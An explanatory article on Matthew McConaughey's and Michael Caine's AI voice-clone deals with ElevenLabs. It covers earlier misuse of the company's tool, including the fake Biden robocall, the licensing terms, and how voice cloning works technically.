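# Matthew McConaughey's and Michael Caine's AI voice deals with ElevenLabs

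## The company, the actors and the misuse that came before

On 11 November 2025, at its first Summit in San Francisco, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced separate deals with the actors Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine for AI copies of their voices. McConaughey, who is also an investor in the company, uses his copy to release his own newsletter in Spanish. Caine lets other people use his through a reading app and the Iconic Marketplace, a request-based service for licensing famous voices that the company opened the same day. Some listings date the deals to August 2026, but they describe this announcement, and no new agreement from that month is known.

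A voice clone is a computer model's reproduction of one person's voice, and it can speak words the person never recorded. It depends on text to speech, software that turns written text into spoken audio. A voice licence is a contract in which a rights holder permits stated uses of a clone. The rights holder is whoever can give that permission, which may be the living person, a dead person's heirs or estate, or a company they have authorised. Anyone with a decent recording and the right software can make a clone without a licence, and people were doing so with ElevenLabs' own tool well before the company signed any stars.

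Both actors are Oscar winners whose voices many listeners recognise. McConaughey, 56 at the time of the announcement, has a slow Texan drawl and a catchphrase that Quartz used as its headline, *Alright, alright, alright*. Caine, then 92, kept his Cockney accent through a long film career. When ElevenLabs released an audiobook of the *Odyssey* in his cloned voice in June 2026, Vázquez (2026), in *Una IA clona la voz de Michael Caine para un audiolibro*, quoted one of the people in charge calling him a national treasure whose voice means a lot to a great many people. The description comes from a seller, but it does identify what is being sold, which is the public's attachment to Caine's voice. ElevenLabs already had more than 10,000 other voices in its library, so a buyer would choose Caine because listeners recognise him, not just to have a script read clearly.

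### What ElevenLabs is

Piotr Dąbkowski, a former machine-learning engineer at Google, and Mati Staniszewski, formerly of the data-analysis firm Palantir, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. Both grew up in Poland, and they reportedly got the idea from watching badly dubbed American films. Dubbing normally replaces the actor's voice with someone else's. According to the Associated Press's *Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey partner with ElevenLabs for AI voice cloning* (2025), the company first built its technology to carry the speaker's own voice and emotion into the new language, for films, audiobooks and video games. McConaughey's Spanish newsletter is fairly close to that original purpose, while licensing Caine's voice to other people is a different business that came later.

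The company has grown fast. Its first funding round, in 2022, valued it at $9 million, according to ElevenLabs (2026). By January 2024 its valuation was $1.1 billion. In September 2025 the company let employees sell shares at a valuation of $6.6 billion, and ElevenLabs' *Announcing an Employee Tender Offer at $6.6B valuation* put the staff at over 330, up from 70 a year before. Five months later, Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026) reported a $500 million round led by the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Another employee share sale, announced on 30 September 2026, doubled the valuation to $22 billion.

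Famous voices probably account for little of ElevenLabs' business. The company sells text to speech, cloning, dubbing, transcription and AI-generated music, but its fastest-growing product is voice agents, which talk with a business's customers to do things like arrange a refund or renew an insurance policy. The company says these agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week and that business customers bring in 55% of its revenue. The star voices matter more for its standing in entertainment, where it has been looking for customers and investors. Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026) listed the actors Jamie Foxx and Eva Longoria among a new group of investors in May 2026 and described ElevenLabs as one of the AI startups trying to expand into Hollywood. Performers had some reason to be wary of the company, because people had misused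 its cloning tool in its first weeks.

### Famous voices without permission

ElevenLabs opened a trial version of its software to the public in January 2023. Users could upload a voice sample, type some text and get back audio of that voice reading it. Vice reported that, according to the company, a clean recording of over a minute was enough. Cloning was free at first, and users could stay anonymous.

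Within days, posters on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum, were sharing clips of imitated celebrity voices. In one, a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. In another, a voice very like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Fake clips of politicians followed. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023) described a news video of President Joe Biden talking about tanks, which had been doctored so that he appeared to give a speech attacking transgender people. The doctored video drew hundreds of thousands of views in a week, though most Twitter users seem to have doubted that Biden would say this.

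The evidence tying the 4chan clips to ElevenLabs was circumstantial. A post with a wide selection of the clips linked to the trial version of the company's tool. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reported that many posts mentioned ElevenLabs and that some users said the company had banned them. ElevenLabs never identified particular clips, but it came close to an admission on 30 January, when it wrote on Twitter of a "crazy weekend" and "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases".

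The same message listed safeguards under consideration: asking for payment details or full identification, or having staff check every cloning request by hand. The measures that followed two days later were milder than manual checks. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reported that the company would stop free users from creating custom voices, launch a tool for detecting AI-generated audio and ban accounts reported for harmful content. ElevenLabs also said it could trace any clip back to the user who generated it. These measures make abuse a little more expensive and easier to trace, but they don't establish whether the person uploading a voice has any right to use it. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lajka that tracing would not undo the harm once a clip was out. No single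 company could prevent this kind of cloning either, because free software could already do the same job. The Associated Press used one such program to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes.

A year later the safeguards failed more publicly. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a robocall, an automated phone call that plays a recording, in what sounded like Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for the November election. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, a political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script and sent it on the Saturday to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools (a street magician, by Kramer's account). The acquaintance made the recording with ElevenLabs'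 software that same day, for $150. By 7:12 on Sunday evening a calling firm had placed 9,581 calls. Each one displayed a phone number belonging to the household of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved.

Identifying the software used to produce the voice took more skill than producing it. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that when Bloomberg ran a recording of the call through ElevenLabs' own detection tool, the tool gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from the company. Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection firm, then removed the background noise and silence, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems. It concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When Bloomberg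 ran Pindrop's cleaned-up version through the same detection tool, the likelihood rose to 84%. A moderator on the company's support forum explained that the tool could recognise ElevenLabs audio only from the raw file. A voter who picks up the phone doesn't have that file, so the tool was of little use against this kind of fraud.

The payment rule from 2023 was in force by then, but someone still cloned the sitting president's voice. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, a person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues. In an interview shortly before, Staniszewski had said that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive. He had also said that five of its 40 staff worked on content moderation. The company's rules at the time still allowed clones of politicians if listeners could tell the result was parody.

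The legal consequences fell on Kramer. The FCC fined him $6 million under a law against misleading caller ID. A jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He did not defend a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters, which says a federal court entered judgment against him under the Voting Rights Act, a telephone consumer law and two state laws on political messages. The FCC fine and the civil judgment punished deceiving and intimidating voters by phone, and neither was based on Biden having a right to his own voice.

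The robocall led ElevenLabs to change its approach. It had mostly relied on finding abusers afterwards, but in February 2024 it began to block certain voices in advance, starting with those of candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain, as GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* recounts. The company called these "no-go voices". ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* later reported that the list covered hundreds of candidates, officials and other political figures, as well as celebrities.

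The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) provides some outside evidence on how well the early version worked. Researchers tried to clone politicians' voices with six commercial tools, and ElevenLabs was the only one to identify and block the voices of American and British politicians. Two competitors, Speechify and PlayHT, each produced convincing clones in all 40 of their trials. But ElevenLabs allowed clones of major European Union politicians, which is roughly what one would expect from a blocklist that began with two countries. Bloomberg's *Hot AI Startup Tied to Fake Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* (2024) describes a July 2024 partnership that also gave ElevenLabs access to the tools of Reality Defender, a firm that detects deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images of real people).

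This history largely explains why a company that sells cloning would want a licensed catalogue. The 2023 clips were ugly, but they showed that people want to hear famous voices say new things. Blocking those voices stops trolls, but it also prevents deals between advertisers who would pay and actors who would agree. Licences let the company sell to those advertisers while still refusing everyone else. ElevenLabs presents the Iconic Marketplace as solving a "key ethical challenge" in AI media, which can be true even though the company also had a commercial reason to build it. The catalogue has no effect on clones that people make with other software.

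### The estate voices of 2024

ElevenLabs first tried the idea with dead actors. In early July 2024, a week after launching its Reader App (now ElevenReader), which reads articles, e-books and documents aloud, it added the voices of Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier. These were estate voices, meaning clones of dead people's voices licensed by their heirs or the heirs' agents. One management firm, CMG Worldwide, represented all four estates. CMG Worldwide's *AI Firm ElevenLabs Sets Audio Reader Pact With Judy Garland, James Dean* (2024) gives examples of the intended use, such as Garland's voice reading *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and Olivier's reading a Sherlock Holmes story. By that autumn, the voice of Dean, who died in 1955, was available to read *The Legend of Sleepy Hollow* for Halloween, according to Bloomberg's *With AI, Dead Celebrities Are Working Again*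 (2024).

In *Listen to your favorite books and articles voiced by Judy Garland*, ElevenLabs restricted the four voices to individual streaming inside the app and kept them out of the library that customers use to make content for sharing. A fan could have Garland's voice read a novel but could not use it in an advertisement. This was a fairly cautious first step for an estate, since the terms gave nobody else a recording to publish. The heirs approved the setting in which people would hear the voice but did not control the words, because the app reads whatever text the listener loads into it.

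Garland's daughter, the singer and actress Liza Minnelli, said at the time on behalf of her mother's estate that the family expected the app to bring new fans. Sixteen months later, Minnelli's own voice was on the Iconic Marketplace. The Independent's *Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine sign deal with AI company* counted 28 voices there at the launch. Most of those it named belonged to dead figures such as John Wayne, Mark Twain and Amelia Earhart, but a few belonged to living performers, including Art Garfunkel. CMG Worldwide was again a supplier, according to ElevenLabs' *Announcing Partnership with Sir Michael Caine to Newly Launched Iconic Marketplace*. The app was for individual listeners, whereas the marketplace takes requests from companies that want a famous voice in their advertisements and productions, and each request goes to the rights holder. Caine agreed to both, so his clone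 reads to listeners in the app, as Garland's does, and companies can apply to use it in work they release to the public.

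## What each actor agreed to

Much of the coverage treated the two deals as one, as in heise online's *Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine license their voices for AI company*. That headline is a fair summary of Caine's deal, but it is misleading about McConaughey's, because neither he nor ElevenLabs has said that he hires out his voice. It also omits that he owns part of the company.

An actor can be involved with a company like ElevenLabs in three ways. He can use a clone of his voice to put out work under his own name. He can license the clone to other people, who choose the words and usually pay him. Or he can own shares in the company, which doesn't require a clone because a shareholder gains when the business grows, whichever voices it sells.

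McConaughey owns shares in ElevenLabs and uses his voice clone himself, while Caine lets others use his. ElevenLabs mentioned no investment by Caine when it announced his deal. ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Adds Well-Known Voices to Its Iconic Marketplace* (2025) quotes the technology site Gizmodo's prediction that the deals would "irk AI opponents in wildly different ways", McConaughey's because he had financial ties to the company and Caine's because he had become the face of its marketplace.

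The two men also run different risks. McConaughey publishes the newsletter his clone reads, so he is responsible for anything foolish in it. Caine's clone may read advertisements that clients write, and his main protection against a foolish line is that he or his representative can refuse the job.

### McConaughey's Spanish newsletter

McConaughey publishes a newsletter, *Lyrics of Livin'*, by email and on YouTube. Under the deal, ElevenLabs' software produces a Spanish audio edition in his cloned voice. The first one was due on 14 November 2025, three days after the announcement, according to TheWrap's *Matthew McConaughey, Michael Caine Partner With ElevenLabs to Produce AI Replicas*.

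McConaughey does not speak Spanish, heise online reports, so his voice clone can make recordings that he couldn't make himself without first learning the language. This is a stronger reason for using a clone than saving a few days of an actor's time.

McConaughey said he started the newsletter to share stories and ideas "in my own voice", and that a Spanish edition would reach more people. The phrase only partly fits the Spanish edition. The ideas are his and the audio sounds like him, but he never spoke the sentences, and if he doesn't understand Spanish, he has to rely on someone else to check that they mean what he wrote. ElevenLabs did not say in its announcement who translates the text or who checks the translation.

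It is also unclear whether he pays for the service. In two nearly identical summaries on its announcement page, ElevenLabs calls him an investor and early supporter, but one adds that he is now a "customer" and the other a "creator". A customer normally pays, but a creator might get the service free in return for the publicity. No price or fee is public, whether paid by him or to him.

### When he invested

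Accounts conflict on when McConaughey invested in ElevenLabs, even within the company's own announcement. ElevenLabs called him a "new investor" in the headline but quoted him in the text as saying he had been an investor "for several years now". Silicon Canals' *Voice AI unicorn ElevenLabs announces McConaughey as early investor and launch partner* repeated both versions without noting the contradiction, and ETCentric wrote that he was signing on as an investor. TheWrap reported that he had invested an undisclosed sum and had collaborated with the company since 2022. Reform Austin's *Matthew McConaughey Gives His Voice to AI, And It Speaks Spanish!* dated the collaboration to the company's founding that year.

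Most of these accounts are consistent if "new" refers to the disclosure, not the purchase. ElevenLabs wrote that it was revealing a relationship that had existed for years, and its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, thanked McConaughey for his "continued" support. McConaughey's own statement is probably the best evidence, since he knows when he invested and the company chose to publish his statement. He may also have bought shares early and then more in 2025, which would make both descriptions true. The 2022 date in the press is weaker evidence because it refers to working together, and a person can advise or promote a company for some time before owning any of it.

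How much he has gained depends heavily on when he invested. ElevenLabs' valuation in September 2026 was about 2,400 times its valuation at its first funding round in 2022, but only 20 times its valuation in January 2024. His return would be lower in either case, because a company issues new shares when it raises money, which reduces the fraction of the company that each older share represents. Without the date, the sum or the size of his stake, outsiders can't tell whether the investment is a minor or substantial part of his wealth.

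McConaughey had a financial interest in the technology when he praised it. He ended his statement by encouraging everyone building voice products to "keep going". His praise may well be sincere, since people tend to invest in things they already like. But many reports quoted it as an actor's verdict on AI, when it was a shareholder's opinion of the company's field.

### Whether anyone can hire McConaughey's voice

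Some reports put McConaughey's voice in the Iconic Marketplace. Quartz said that his digital voice was now inside ElevenLabs, then immediately described the marketplace and added that Caine had joined the roster "too". Heise online also described the marketplace, then listed other celebrities working with the company "in addition to McConaughey". Unthank (2026) called McConaughey another famous "signee" in *The Odyssey … With an AI Twist*.

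The catalogue doesn't support this. On 24 November 2026, ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* listed 39 voices, 26 of real people and 13 of characters owned by the toy company Hasbro, such as Optimus Prime and Mr. Potato Head. The list included Caine but not McConaughey. McConaughey was also missing in June 2026 from the twelve voices featured in *Iconic Voices*, the collection of famous narrators in the company's reading app, ElevenReader. Caine was listed first in that collection.

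Most likely, McConaughey never offered his voice for hire, and reporters combined two announcements from one event. ElevenLabs' announcement of his deal covered only the newsletter and the investment, and the company announced Caine's marketplace licence separately on the same day. McConaughey's absence from the marketplace list is not conclusive, because the list changes. Liza Minnelli and the computer scientist Alan Turing were both in the marketplace at its launch, and neither was on the list a year later. McConaughey could in principle have been listed for a time, or he could license his voice privately.

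### Caine's reasons

In the statement ElevenLabs published, Caine said that after years of lending his voice to stories, he was now helping others find theirs. "It's not about replacing voices; it's about amplifying them," he said. He also spoke of preserving his own voice and anyone else's.

These reasons suit ElevenLabs' ordinary products better than they suit Caine's own licence. Someone who clones their own voice, perhaps because they are losing it to illness, gets a tool for being heard. An advertiser who hires Caine's clone is borrowing his voice rather than finding its own. The statement omits payment, as such announcements usually do, though money was presumably part of the appeal.

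Some other remarks that circulated as Caine's came from his AI voice clone. ETCentric, drawing on the trade paper Variety, describes a promotional film in which the AI-generated voice says that people meet each new technology with caution, "and rightly so", but that creativity always prevails. Nobody has reported that Caine wrote or approved the script, and unless he did, it isn't evidence of what he thinks.

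### Listeners in the app, companies in the marketplace

Caine's clone reaches the public through two channels. One is the ElevenReader app, which reads text aloud in any of more than 1,000 voices. According to ElevenReader's *Listen to anything in voices you'll love*, listeners can supply an e-book, a PDF, a link to an article, a photographed page or pasted text. The free plan allows about ten hours of listening a month, and an $11 monthly subscription effectively removes the limit. The app's own catalogue includes an e-book of Homer's *The Odyssey* (2026), which anyone can hear in Caine's voice or another.

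Like Judy Garland's heirs in 2024, Caine agreed to the use of a voice clone in ElevenLabs's app without approving each text it reads. The app has more than five million installations, so it would hardly be practical for him to review every text, and ElevenLabs describes no such check. His clone could read someone a novel he dislikes without his knowledge.

The damage is limited because the audio, like that of the estate voices, is supposed to stay inside the app. ElevenLabs' *ElevenReader Terms* (2025) restrict ordinary users to personal, non-commercial listening, require them to be adults with the rights to anything they upload, and bind them to the company's list of prohibited uses. A determined person could still record the audio with a second phone, but most people would gain little from that, and publishing the recording would break the terms.

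In the Iconic Marketplace, by contrast, Caine or someone he has authorised must approve each project in advance, because the audio is meant for the public, in advertisements, documentaries, games, audiobooks or podcasts. Companies pay to use the voice, as SuperHeroHype's *The Odyssey* (2026) notes, and each licence is supposed to set out what the client may do with it, where and for how long. Unthank joked that Caine could now earn money even from advertisements for ear-wax remover, though he or his representative would have to approve them first.

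### The *Odyssey* audiobook

ElevenLabs itself made the best-known use of the clone so far. On 23 June 2026, less than four weeks before Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey* opened, it released a free 13-hour audiobook of the poem through its new production arm, ElevenProductions. TheWrap's *AI Version of Michael Caine Narrates 'The Odyssey' Audiobook* reports that four producers made it in six weeks from a 19th-century translation, using 20 other AI voices alongside Caine's. The company's marketing head said the audiobook was partly meant to show authors what the app could do.

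The labelling of Caine's AI narration varied. One page for Homer's *The Odyssey* (2026) credits "Sir Michael Caine's™ AI Voice". The catalogue entry for Homer's *Odyssey* names "Sir Michael Caine™" as narrator and mentions the AI replica only in the description, so someone who skips the description could think Caine read the book himself. Caine said it "was a pleasure to be a part of this retelling".

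Mint's *Michael Caine's AI voice to narrate 'The Odyssey' audiobook* described online reactions as mixed. Variety's *'The Odyssey'* (2026) quoted a reader who wondered why Caine hadn't simply recorded the audiobook in his pyjamas. The audiobook narrator Edoardo Ballerini, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *The 'Odyssey,' One of the World's Oldest Stories, Gets a Modern Spin*, feared that publishers would license celebrity voices for more and more projects and leave less work for everyone else. Both objected to using a clone at all, so their comments are little evidence of how good it sounds over 13 hours.

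The listening figures and ratings don't help much either. The app showed about 39,400 listens by early November, but not how many people finished. The recording's perfect score came from only 15 ratings. The catalogue's 4.1 stars combine more than a million ratings from Goodreads, Amazon and other sites, so they aren't specific to this recording.

### The listening study of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) announced a study of how well people can tell real speech from AI speech. Ben Gibb-Reid at York and Jennifer Williams at the University of Southampton lead the study. Participants will hear samples of Caine's voice clone and real recordings of him, and the researchers will look for features of speech that identify the real voice. This second public use of the clone may explain why some listings date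 the deals to August 2026.

McConaughey has no part in the study, which involves no new commercial licence. Caine said he was pleased to support research that might protect artists' rights and the public. The university adds that he polices unauthorised uses of his name, image and likeness. That suggests a more practical motive for licensing his voice than those in his 2025 statement, because an actor can more easily argue against unlicensed copies when people can pay for an official one.

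The university describes the clone as "created and officially licensed by ElevenLabs". If the wording is exact, ElevenLabs can grant at least some permissions itself. But it may be loose phrasing in a press release, and Caine clearly supported this use.

### The arrangements compared

The table sets McConaughey's newsletter beside Caine's two channels.

| | McConaughey's newsletter | Caine in ElevenReader | Caine in the Iconic Marketplace |
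|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the words | McConaughey, then whoever translates them | The listener | The client |
| Who approves | McConaughey, as publisher | Nobody, text by text; the app's rules apply | Caine or his authorised representative, project by project |
| Who pays | Undisclosed | Subscribers; the free plan costs nothing | The client |
| Who profits | McConaughey, as publisher and shareholder; ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs; Caine's share is undisclosed | Caine and ElevenLabs, on undisclosed terms |
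| Who hears it | The newsletter's Spanish-speaking audience | One listener at a time | The client's audience |

The *Odyssey* audiobook doesn't fit either of the columns for Caine. ElevenLabs chose the poem, produced the recording and published it to everyone in its app, so no listener supplied the text and no outside client asked for the voice. ElevenLabs also produced the promotional film. Caine publicly endorsed the audiobook, so he probably knew of it in advance, but it isn't known whether his agreement required ElevenLabs to ask him or already allowed the company to make its own productions.

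McConaughey's interests also overlap more than the table suggests. As an ElevenLabs shareholder, he benefits very slightly whenever someone pays for Caine's voice. Caine's income from his own clone presumably depends on demand for his voice.

### What remains undisclosed

Neither contract is public, and the gaps cover most of what another actor would want to know before signing something similar.

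Caine's fee is unknown, as is how ElevenLabs calculates it. *AI name is Michael Caine*, an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, says the company pays the performers in its voice library each time someone uses their voice. That library supplied the voices for the other parts in the *Odyssey*. A star might be paid the same way, receive a flat sum, or both.

The length of Caine's agreement with ElevenLabs is also unknown, as neither has published it. Each marketplace licence is supposed to have its own time limit, but that limit applies to the deal between Caine's side and a client, not to the contract that lets ElevenLabs offer his voice.

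The only hint about exclusivity is that ElevenReader advertises "exclusive licenses" for its famous voices as a group. This could mean that no other reading app may offer Caine's voice clone, or that he may not license a clone to anyone else for any purpose. It doesn't establish whether he may still record an audiobook in person for another publisher.

Neither Caine nor ElevenLabs has said whether he can later withdraw his voice, which would mean stopping new uses and perhaps deleting the model that produces it. The app's terms let ElevenLabs remove titles from its catalogue when a rights holder asks, but that is a much smaller step.

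Caine is 93 and ElevenLabs already sells the voices of dead actors, so the use of his voice after his death is a practical question. It is not publicly known whether his heirs would inherit the power to approve projects, the agreement would end, or it would continue under terms he has already set.

ElevenLabs has not identified the recordings behind either clone. Unthank wrote that Caine supplied "a handful of vocal samples" but gave no source. It is also unclear whether the company may use McConaughey's clone for anything besides the newsletter, and whether that would change if he sold his shares.

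## How a voice is cloned and made to speak another language

ElevenLabs has not published the design of its voice models. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, call the newest model's architecture "entirely new" but don't describe it. Researchers elsewhere have explained how comparable systems work, and what ElevenLabs tells its customers about cloning is broadly consistent with those explanations.

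### From text to a particular voice

A modern system first reduces a recording to a numerical description of the speaker, which researchers call an embedding. Two recordings of one person should give similar lists of numbers even when the words differ, and recordings of two people should give different lists. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used lists of 192 numbers to find, for each of 220 speakers, the other speaker who sounded most alike. They scored each pair by cosine similarity:

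similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

a and b are the two speakers' lists. The top of the fraction multiplies them number by number and adds the results, and the bottom divides out their overall size. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the lists have the same pattern. The closest matches scored 0.6 on average, so even sound-alikes had noticeably different lists.

Next, a model predicts audio from a text and an embedding. *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer* (Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes cloning as an extension of text to speech in which the system also uses the embedding to generate the audio. Developers train such a model on transcribed speech from many people. It learns p(audio | text, speaker), the probability of each possible stretch of audio given the words and the speaker. A short sample can be enough to clone a voice because the model has already learned the general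 patterns of speech, so the sample only has to supply what is particular to one person.

The last step turns the prediction into sound. A sound file holds tens of thousands of values per second, so many systems predict a compressed version and use a decoder to expand it. *When voices can be cloned*, a paper about singers and AI audio, describes one published example, NaturalSpeech 2. The system combines a neural audio codec, which compresses and restores sound, with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until speech remains. It was trained on 44,000 hours of audio, or about five years.

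ElevenLabs probably does something similar, since its technical explainer *Voice cloning* mentions a "voice codec" that affects the sound of everything a clone produces. The explainer also says that a clone stores learned patterns of a voice, not recordings of it, so the 13-hour *Odyssey* audiobook is not made of words cut from Caine's films.

### Quick clones, studio clones and archive voices

ElevenLabs offers two kinds of voice clone. For an instant clone, the software uses a short sample as a reference each time it generates speech, without changing the model. For a professional clone, ElevenLabs trains the model further on one person's recordings, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The table draws on that explainer, ElevenLabs' help guide (also called *Voice cloning*), and an article for the company's site, Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional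 Voice Cloning*.

| | Instant clone | Professional clone |
|---|---|---|
| Audio needed | At least 10 seconds; 1 to 2 minutes recommended | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| Change to the model | None | Further training on the speaker |
| Waiting time | Moments | Usually 3 to 6 hours |
| Main weakness | Uncommon accents, unusual voices and emotions absent from the sample | Flaws in the recordings become part of the clone |

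An instant clone made from calm narration may sound like someone else when it reads angry lines. A professional clone handles them better because its training recordings can include a wider range of speech. Limebear recommends professional clones for audiobooks and advertising, the main uses of Caine's voice, and calls the result "virtually indistinguishable" from the original, though that is a seller's description. ElevenLabs hasn't said which method it used for either actor, but the professional method seems likely for a voice that companies pay to hire.

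When Eleven v4 came out in September 2026, Infobae's *La IA solo necesita 10 segundos de audio para clonar la voz* (2026) reported that it could clone anyone's voice from 10 seconds of speech and called this a drastic reduction. ElevenLabs had asked for about a minute in January 2023. But OpenAI had already built its six preset voices from 15-second samples by professional actors, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in June 2024. Willison (2024) had assumed that a company would use far more audio for its flagship voices. The startup Resemble AI advertises a free model that needs five seconds of audio, according to The Decoder's *Resemble AI drops Chatterbox Turbo, an open-source text-to-speech model*.

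Ten seconds is the minimum for an instant clone, but ElevenLabs recommends a minute or two for a good one. Beyond two or three minutes, more audio adds little and can make the clone less stable. The low minimum matters most to people who have very little audio of someone, including fraudsters with a voicemail greeting, and makes little difference to an actor who can spend an afternoon in a studio.

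A voice licensed by an estate, such as James Dean's, is harder to clone because nobody can make new recordings. Cloning can use the same two methods, but it has to start from whatever recordings survive. Film soundtracks mix the actor's voice with music, effects and other people's voices. Software can separate one speaker from the rest, but ElevenLabs warns that it becomes unreliable when voices overlap or when the speaker talks only in short turns, as people in films often do. Separation also leaves faint distortions, which further training can build into the clone.

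An actor's archive is also inconsistent because it contains different characters, recorded on different microphones over several decades. ElevenLabs advises customers to keep one tone and one accent throughout their samples, because otherwise the clone may become unstable. Anyone building Caine's clone from films would have to decide whether it should sound like him in *Alfie*, made in 1966, or like him at 92, when he signed the licence. A living actor can avoid most of these problems by reading a script into a good microphone.

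### One sentence of the newsletter in Spanish

Suppose an issue of McConaughey's newsletter, *Lyrics of Livin'*, ends with the invented line "Thanks for listening, y'all, and keep on livin'." A person or program first has to translate it. A literal "sigan viviendo" could sound like advice to stay alive, so a better version might be "Gracias a todos por escuchar, y sigan disfrutando de la vida", which tells people to keep enjoying life. This wording ties the newsletter to a region, because Latin American speakers use "sigan" to address a group, whereas a friendly speaker in Spain would say "seguid". The translation also loses the "y'all" and the dropped *g*, which marked the speaker in writing as an informal Southerner.

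The software then has to work out the pronunciation. Spanish spelling is fairly regular, but the *c* in "gracias" sounds like *s* in Latin America and like English *th* in most of Spain. The *r* is a quick tap of the tongue, and the *v* in "vida" is closer to an English *b*. The model has to learn these pronunciations from the Spanish speakers in its training data, because McConaughey's recordings are in English. If a word comes out wrong, a producer can spell it in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which Eleven v4 follows more reliably than earlier models, according to Staniszewski and Dabkowski.

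The clone can keep McConaughey's timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two people apart when they sing the same note. It can also keep his usual pitch, any roughness or breathiness, and perhaps some of his unhurried pace. His drawl is harder to carry into Spanish because much of it consists of stretching and bending English vowels. Spanish vowels are short and steady, and a Spanish speaker who stretched them that way would sound foreign.

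ElevenLabs has aimed to preserve a voice's identity across languages since at least its Multilingual v2 model, which supported 28 languages, The Decoder reported. Eleven v4 supports more than 90. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that a voice cloned in one language now takes on a native speaker's accent in another and no longer drifts back towards its original accent partway through. This implies that earlier models did drift, so the first issues of the newsletter's Spanish edition, which began ten months before v4, may have slipped towards an English speaker's accent in places.

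Accuracy is hard to define for a Spanish clone of McConaughey's voice. Listeners can compare an English clone with his films, but no recording exists of him speaking fluent Spanish. If he learned the language now, he would probably have an American accent, so making the clone sound more native would make it less like him, though audiences may well prefer it.

ElevenLabs also sells a dubbing model, Dubbing v2, which TVBEurope's *ElevenLabs delivers emotionally nuanced AI dubbing* describes as working directly from the original spoken performance instead of a transcript. If McConaughey read the newsletter aloud in English, dubbing could carry over the places where he slowed down or sounded amused. Text to speech works from written text, so it has no performance to carry over. ElevenLabs has not said which method produces the Spanish edition.

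### Who directs the performance

An actor recording a line decides which word to stress, how long to pause and whether to sound sincere, usually with a director listening. With text to speech, the software and whoever operates it determine the stress, pauses and tone.

The actor influences the result once, when recording the sample. According to ElevenLabs, a clone picks up cadence, the length of pauses, breathiness and a habit of saying "um". An actor would normally give a new performance for each script, but the clone starts from the performance in the sample every time. Customers can change a clone's accent or tone only by using different samples.

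Eleven v4 infers a default tone and pace for each new text from its words and context. Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski* explains that ElevenLabs first worked with voice coaches to label the emotion in its recordings, so human judgement shaped those defaults. How a clone reads a sad line therefore depends partly on what the coaches heard as sadness in other people's voices.

A producer can then override the default by typing directions in square brackets, such as "laughs" or "said angrily in French accent". Infobae gives the example of a reading that starts calmly, becomes enthusiastic and ends on a restrained pause. The producer can also generate a line several times and keep the best version. ElevenLabs' four producers made these choices for the *Odyssey*, but the client might make them for an advertisement in Caine's voice.

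McConaughey knows which word matters most in a sentence he wrote, but he can't easily hear whether the clone has stressed the right one in Spanish. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) also note in *Finding the Human Voice in AI* that clones often reproduce a speaker's intonation, the natural rise and fall of pitch, poorly. Intonation is one of the main ways an actor gives a line its meaning.

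### What people hear in Caine's accent

Caine's accent is a large part of what ElevenLabs licenses. A lecturer in theatre voice at the University of Melbourne explained why in a March 2026 essay in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Caine was born in London in 1933 to a fish-market worker and a cleaner who also worked as a cook, and he speaks with a Cockney accent, associated with the working class of the city's East End. Most actors his age learned Received Pronunciation, the accent of the educated upper classes, for the stage. Caine decided not to. He said he could have taken voice lessons but thought he might "fight the class system in England" by keeping his accent.

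The essay uses the sociolinguist Asif Agha's term "enregisterment" for the process by which the public comes to associate a way of speaking with a certain kind of person. Queen Elizabeth II's accent, for example, signified royalty and wealth. Films, books and comedy sketches pass these associations on, and Caine's films did a lot to spread the ones attached to Cockney. The accent is also becoming rarer, as younger Londoners increasingly speak a newer dialect, Multicultural London English. On this account, a company that uses Caine's cloned voice also gets its associations with a social type and a period of British life.

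This explains the appeal of the accent better than the appeal of Caine himself, whose voice also reminds listeners of particular films and of a working-class man who became a star without changing how he spoke. The clone can evoke those memories, although it has no such history. The essay also raises the question of whether listeners will give a text more authority because a cultural icon seems to be reading it.

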